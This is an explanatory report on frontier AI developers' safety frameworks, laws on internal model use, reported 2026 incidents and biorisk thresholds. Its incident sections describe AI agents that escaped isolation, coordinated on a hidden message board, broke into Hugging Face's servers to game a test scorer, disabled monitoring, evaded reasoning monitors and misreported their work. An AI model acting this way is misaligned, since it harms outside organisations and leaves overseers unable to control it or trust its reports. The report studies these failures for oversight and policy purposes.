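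In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, but it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. It had not made that update by August 2026, when it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its model Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability, and it promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

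By then OpenAI had new controls, and it let some of Astra's training and testing continue under them while it kept the rest on hold. This is looser than a complete halt, although the framework allows work to resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote those safeguards under pressure, when it already had the model.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It said it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the system. It monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. OpenAI does not appear to have published a full replacement for the 2025 framework by then, so readers have a description of the new practice without new thresholds.

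Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Because the commitment covers training, it applies to research hazards as well as deployment hazards. The required measures still depended on who would use the model. For general access, Anthropic required intensive attempts to break the safeguards, while for internal use and sufficiently trusted users it relied on access controls and monitoring.

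Thresholds for internal dangers were already getting hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the general promise. Since then Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it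 has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet do the same.

In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, "highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automation had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Below that demanding standard, Anthropic decides whether to pause, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

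In exchange, the new policy requires Anthropic to publish more information. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must cover some models it uses only internally, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

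This is a better account of research hazards than the earlier policy required, but a weaker promise to prevent them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI partly accepts that trade-off because it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs security against theft as well as measures against misuse. The September 2025 version requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before an external launch. For models with advanced abilities in AI research, it extends this requirement to large-scale internal deployment. Like OpenAI's rule on cyberattack, this makes the protection depend on what the model can do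 inside the company.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that several of these policies share. Anthropic's change shows how much such a condition can depend on what competitors do.

### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI now cover some internal use, mainly by requiring developers to explain how they manage it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. SB 53 does not require developers to get permission before using a powerful model internally.

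As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much of California's approach, including on internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life and to protecting against insiders and against models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, so a developer could argue that a model it never offers to anyone falls outside the Act.

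OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. It covers risks from developing, storing and using a model, as well as from deploying it. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far lower than the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. However, the assessment process applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where it covers risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Read literally, this assessment excludes an employee's misuse of an unreleased model, though OpenAI's separate security programme covers risks from staff.

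### What outsiders still cannot see

The information these rules produce often stays with the company or the government. California exempts the summaries of internal risk from its public-records law. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for major deployments, so it need not say much about a model it uses only internally. Outsiders therefore may not know which unreleased models a company is running, what systems those models can reach, or how often they have exceeded their instructions.

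Anthropic's reports disclose more, but the company decides which internal models are risky enough to include and what to redact. GovAI values the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. An important internal model could go a long time without meeting these conditions.

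Placing independent evaluators inside a company would reduce the reliance on self-reporting. Amodei wants legislation to require these embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's, and he says Anthropic has begun working with some. They could examine a model before its release and ask staff about incidents that were never made public. They would still depend on the company's own records, which may have gaps. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that before it made changes in the summer of 2026, its monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

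## Have models done harm before they were released?

In July 2026, several OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a promise to keep it from the public would not have prevented the attack.

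### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198.

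Most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. Agents running on Sol also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but agents had been getting around both limits since May, during training. One left a note for others in a shared internal service, and two weeks later another reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the service in early July, the people leading the response didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

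Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

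Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of at least one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform. They then gained administrator access to a group of research computers on OpenAI's own networks. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. By then, Hugging Face had announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and made its role public on 21 July. It said that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

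The agents were trying to pass the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but reasoned that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flags, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents searching for solutions online, but also describes their attempts to get past the scorer.

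Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if it had received permission. Others left after writing that the attack was unethical.

OpenAI concluded that the models were misaligned and that its safeguards had gaps. It identified four contributing behaviours: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had also reinforced the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test.

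The outside investigation supports the account of what the agents did, but it had limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on site and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they used AI tools, which they called "often-unreliable", for much of the reading. They did not examine OpenAI's earlier training incidents, its response, or the later attack on its own computers. They also said they had considered whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

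### A test without the public safeguards

OpenAI had deliberately left some of its usual safeguards off. To learn what a malicious user could do after getting past a model's refusals, a developer has to test the model with those refusals weakened or absent. OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. In this case, testing for the danger from outside users created a separate danger without their involvement.

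Refusals do pose this dilemma, because a model that declines the task reveals little about its ability. Monitoring avoids it, since somebody can watch a test and stop it without making the model less capable. Before July, OpenAI had systems that monitored the reasoning a model writes down as it works. They covered many training runs and most of the coding that agents did for staff, but not this test.

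OpenAI says the missing safeguards would have helped a great deal. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its newer monitoring system on records of the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) goes further, stating that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

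OpenAI had improved its monitoring by August, but it did so knowing what the agents had done, and the outside investigators did not check these claims. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. Cutting the number of attackers from 700 by that factor would have left seven, and it took only one agent to set up the message board.

Even so, some safeguards that developers build against malicious users can also restrain a model inside the company, because filters and monitors check what a model does no matter who is using it. But identity checks and limits on customers' access would have had no effect on the July attack.

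### Incidents at other companies

Another developer, Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A harmful software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

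ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. ITPro also links incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigured tests from the same supplier, Irregular, which checks AI models for security risks.

A badly configured test can lead a model to attack a real company while it follows its instructions. A checklist and a second person to review the settings may be enough to prevent this. Misconfiguration explains the Hugging Face attack less well, since OpenAI had checked the isolated environment beforehand and the agents got out by finding flaws that nobody knew about.

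### Astra and the pauses in training

On 7 August, less than three weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI warned about Astra, another model, which was still in development and was not involved in the attack. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development too.

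OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors could call in the security team to interrupt risky activity.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI said such a model could cause severe harm if malicious users directed it or if it took unauthorised actions of its own. It noted that the model's own actions were also a danger during internal development.

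Over the next few weeks OpenAI released Astra, with tighter limits on its cyber functions, and then stopped work on its most capable models again. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got past a limit on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The two reports could both be right if OpenAI was reacting to several incidents.

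| When in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Why |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity |
| August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models it planned to release | To secure its training systems after the Hugging Face attack |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | To put stricter safety and security requirements in place first |
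| Late September | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | Agents had reached outside systems without permission |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay within its authority reliably enough |

Malicious users were part of the reason for the August warning about Astra. The other decisions were mainly about what models might do by themselves. A company would have had little reason to halt its own training if it believed the danger began only when customers used the model.

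The pauses were also partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing in August and restarted the largest run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had reported encouraging results for Astra on 1 September. It had built a simulated version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

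OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before the month was over. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Neither fault requires a malicious user. An honest customer could ask for a routine change to a database, and the model could also change another system and misreport what it had done. Vetting customers would not prevent this. Keeping the model from the public protects customers, but company employees who used it would face the same problem.

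By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it had cut off its most capable models' access to the internet and resumed training them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its internal security against both malicious people and misaligned models.

GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1, although the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.1 was better. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may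 behave better in it than elsewhere, so good scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

### Better containment or slower research?

People who accept the facts of these incidents still disagree about what should follow. Some see them as test errors that did little harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. The agents took limited data, and nobody has reported injuries or lasting damage.

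But the agents had access to far more than they used, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems in four regions. The damage stayed small largely because they were looking for clues about a test, and an agent with a different goal could have done much more harm with the same access. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

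Another view is that developers need better containment. OpenAI's response is closer to this view. It includes stronger isolation and monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The July failures support this view, since OpenAI had monitors it did not use and warnings it did not pass on.

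Containment may not keep up. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The September incident came after OpenAI had tightened its controls. If newer models are better at evading monitors, a developer can't assume that a system that would have caught the July attack will catch a later one.

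That is the main argument for pacing the research itself. In his September essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers on how fast they advance, and cooperation between governments. Slower progress would give security staff time to find weaknesses before a more capable model does, but a developer that slowed down without improving its controls would only postpone the problem.

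OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It says it will pace its models' capabilities when its safeguards fall behind, which leaves the company to judge when that has happened. Two American lawmakers want a firmer rule. Semafor reported in September that they had introduced the first bill to pause AI development, though it called the bill largely symbolic.

Although the incidents contradict the claim that danger begins with malicious users, the July attack strengthens the case for worrying about them. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and somebody could then deliberately direct a swarm of agents at a target.

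### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company over how it developed and tested its models. His office argued that the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments" (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

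Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community, and misled people about its safety practices. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

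The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's timeline gives this some support, because a team there had seen agents reach the internet six weeks before the attack. The timeline is less clear on whether OpenAI knowingly took the risk, since the people who handled the problems in early July had not understood what the agents were doing.

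CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta also called the attack one of 80 known incidents, though that number alone doesn't show how serious the others were. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. This may be true, but it supports binding rules for the whole industry more than it defends OpenAI's testing.

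### How independent are OpenAI's assessors?

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
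| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

These subjects are all research hazards, and the assessors will see unreleased models, which outsiders normally can't. The dispute is over how much access they will get. In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Those messages matter because the warning signs in May reached one team at OpenAI but not the people who needed them.

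Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which OpenAI employees the assessors speak to. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' announcements confirm some of the restrictions. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

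In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

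## How do developers define dangerous help with biology and chemistry?

Although the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no malicious user behind them, developers' policies on biology and chemistry still mainly guard against malicious users. In these policies, developers try to specify how much help would be too much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this as an "if-then" commitment, under which the company must add stricter safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous ability. The threshold depends on what an attacker has to do and which steps a model could make easier.

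### From intent to attack

To carry out a biological or chemical attack, someone has to plan it, obtain materials, produce the weapon and release it. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, marks the point at which planning turns into physical work. A text model can still give advice after that point, but a person has to act on it.

| Step | Where a text model could help | What it could not do |
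|---|---|---|
| Planning | Finding, sorting and explaining information | Guarantee that the plan works |
| Obtaining materials | Advising on what the plan needs | Supply the goods, or make a supplier accept an order |
| Production | Explaining methods and suggesting why something failed | Do the laboratory work |
| Release | Helping to organise it | Carry it out, or control what happens afterwards |

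Much of this information is already online. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a model could help in ways a website can't, by sorting reliable information from misleading information and answering questions when an unfamiliar process goes wrong.

How much this would help a novice depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. A researcher writing in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, argues that for now making an AI-designed virus requires a trained technician. The researcher estimates that tens of thousands of workers have such skills, so this barrier stops most people but not everyone.

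### The risk chain

A simple formula combines the steps:

Expected harm per year = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × H

N is the number of people who try in a year. Each p is the chance of getting through one step, given that the person got through the earlier ones, and H is the average harm from a successful attack.

Suppose 200 people try each year and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. All the figures in this table are invented.

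| | No model | Perfect help with planning | Help with production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Materials | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Production | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Release | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Expected deaths per year | 16 | 20 | 800 |

A model that makes every plan perfect adds only four expected deaths a year. Four in five people could already plan well enough, but most of them then fail to get the materials, and nearly all of the rest fail at production. Because production fails so often, help with that step adds 784 expected deaths a year.

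But a step that hardly matters now may matter later, so a developer can't permanently dismiss help with planning on the grounds that production is hard. If production were already at 5%, perfect planning would raise expected deaths from 800 to 1,000, an increase of 200 instead of four.

Righetti (2025) put real estimates into a similar chain in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report on individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. He asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack.

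| Estimate | Today's baseline | With the AI help, and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti: expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Median reviewer: yearly chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Median reviewer: expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records. Their agreement is only limited reassurance, because they were reviewing Righetti's own estimates and everyone was very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the chance with AI help is 0.15% to about 13%.

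He also attributes part of the increase to motivation, assuming that graduates who could make a virus would be twice as likely to try in a given year once they had the AI's help. No laboratory study can test that assumption. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so a person who wants to cause harm may have no new reason to choose biology.

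### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

The chain of steps also matters for deciding which malicious users a threshold should describe. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models a population with many weak actors and very few powerful ones, who all have to complete the same number of steps. In the model, an actor's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for weak actors, rising steeply for those in the middle and levelling off near certainty for strong ones.

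As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

Each extra step stops nine-tenths of the remaining weak actors but only a tenth of the strong ones. Weak actors are a thousand times more numerous, so a successful three-step attack is slightly more likely to come from one of them, but a successful five-step attack almost certainly comes from a strong actor.

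*Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same conclusion more generally. If an attack happens, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, but weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. Montague (2023) cites the model to support the view that weak actors as a class pose most of the danger, but in the model this is true only if an attack takes few steps.

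The case for focusing on novices depends on AI effectively removing steps or making the hardest ones much easier. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts something like this, for much the same reasons as Karnofsky and Amodei.

Cassidy Nelson, one of the model's two creators, has since argued that AI companies pay too much attention to the lone virus terrorist. She made the argument with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, in an article quoted in almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. They think this focus leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

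### The thresholds side by side

The leading developers' thresholds cover both weak and strong actors, though in different ways.

| Threshold | Whose ability counts | Known or novel weapons | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Security for the model; misuse safeguards before outside release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working without people | Novel for experts; either for the model alone | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
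| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (older) | People with a basic background in science or technology | Either | The ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (older) | State programmes that already have experts | Either | The ASL-4 protections |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Known | Classifiers and other protections against misuse |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Novel | Further protections against misuse |
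| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 (September 2025) | People or groups with low to medium resources | Either | Security against theft; a safety case before an outside launch |

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a numbered package of protections. "CB" covers chemical and biological weapons, while the older "CBRN" levels also covered radiological and nuclear ones.

OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. A fixed baseline prevents small increases between models from adding up unnoticed. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections similarly target help beyond what was possible without large language models, according to the company's *Activating ASL3 protections*.

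The policies are vaguer about how much help is too much. OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful" assistance and CB-1 requires a model to help "significantly", according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy. Neither term is defined numerically. If a model raised novices' success from 5% to 9%, two careful developers could disagree about whether it had met the threshold. Righetti's extra 10% of graduates shows what a numerical threshold might look like, although such a threshold would also need a specified task and a fair test.

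At the higher levels, small changes in wording matter a great deal. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) complained that the older CBRN-4 level included helping a second-tier state programme match a first-tier one. A model could therefore give a state considerable help and remain below the threshold.

Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in the spring of 2026. The threshold had described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet it under version 3.3 of the company's policy, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called the change a clarification, not a substantive revision.

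In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to a copy of the system card, *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced malicious users. That finding might well have been enough to cross the threshold under its earlier wording.

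CB-1 is now routine for Anthropic's stronger models. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections.

### The decisions of May and July 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before, while it was still working out whether its ordinary protections would have been enough. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on stand-in tasks for weapons work. Some outside testers also said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested.

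The main addition was a set of classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed them at long exchanges that could guide someone through a whole process, rather than at single facts that anyone can look up, because experts had told it that most of the danger lay in repeated help over a long period.

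ASL-3 also required stronger defences against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, the limits would slow a thief who tried to copy them and make the theft easier to catch.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, a first for an OpenAI product. A month earlier, it had warned that its coming models would probably reach High in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. It added monitoring of conversations about biology, along with other safeguards against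 misuse.

Both companies released their models to the public, but the designations changed the conditions of release. The designations don't establish that a novice could build a weapon with either model, although a headline about a "High" risk can easily give that impression.

### "We cannot rule it out"

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company was not claiming to know its new Claude model was risky, but that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*).

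Suppose a developer sets its threshold at an improvement of ten percentage points in novices' success. A test finds an improvement of six points, but the sample is small and the plausible range runs from one to 12, so the developer can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold. The choice of safeguards then depends on the burden of proof. The developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards if someone has to show that it's dangerous, but applies stricter ones if someone has to show that it's safe.

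Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a model to keep the ordinary ASL-2 protections only if its abilities were, in Anthropic's words, "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, not just probably below them.

The usual justification is that leaving out needed safeguards could lose far more than adding unnecessary ones. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, L the expected loss that stricter safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of those safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if p × L is greater than C. With invented figures, a classifier that costs $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss is worth having if the chance is above 1%. Withholding the model for a year at a cost of $2 billion, to prevent the same loss, would require a chance above 40%. Being unable to rule out the ability is therefore a much stronger reason to add a classifier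 than to withhold the model.

One objection is that no test result could satisfy such a rule. If a model does well, the developer can't rule out danger. If it does badly, the testers may have used poor prompts, or the stand-in task may have missed what matters. A developer could therefore keep saying that it can't rule out danger, and critics could never prove it wrong.

Anthropic's decisions partly answer the objection, because some models did pass. On the day it put Opus 4 under ASL-3, the company released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary protections because Sonnet 4's results were well below the level of concern. It also said it might relax the protections on Opus 4 if that model passed later tests.

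This answer gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic reported that by September 2025 Claude had gone from trailing virology experts to comfortably beating them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Once every new model passes a written test, the test can no longer show that any of them is safe. Only trials with people doing real laboratory work could then provide strong evidence that a model adds little to what people can already do, and those trials are slow and expensive. A developer that wants its rule to be testable should state beforehand what result would change its decision. For instance, it could promise to lift the extra safeguards if the whole plausible range for the model's effect in a trial fell below ten percentage points.

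Anthropic has also applied the burden of proof unevenly. It treated being unable to rule out help for novices as enough to require ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. It later could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help state weapons programmes, but it released that model under ASL-3 rather than ASL-4.

One possible reason is that the next level was harder to adopt. A developer will find it easier to be cautious when the stricter safeguards already exist. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date.

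Later, gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argued that because measurement is difficult, developers are more likely to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold, which is the reverse of the complaint that no model can ever pass. The article, a secondary account, says that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 protections for both CB levels anyway. If so, the company acted as if it doubted its own finding.

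Outsiders have trouble checking these judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on a later model, points out that Anthropic depends on tests that people have to run. These tests may be more realistic than automated ones, but an outside group can't easily repeat them.

### Why biology gets more attention than chemistry

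OpenAI's framework covers biology and chemistry under a single heading, but prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for both. OpenAI's reason is that biological threats could be more severe. Anthropic gives the same reason and adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered some of the material barriers to biological weapons.

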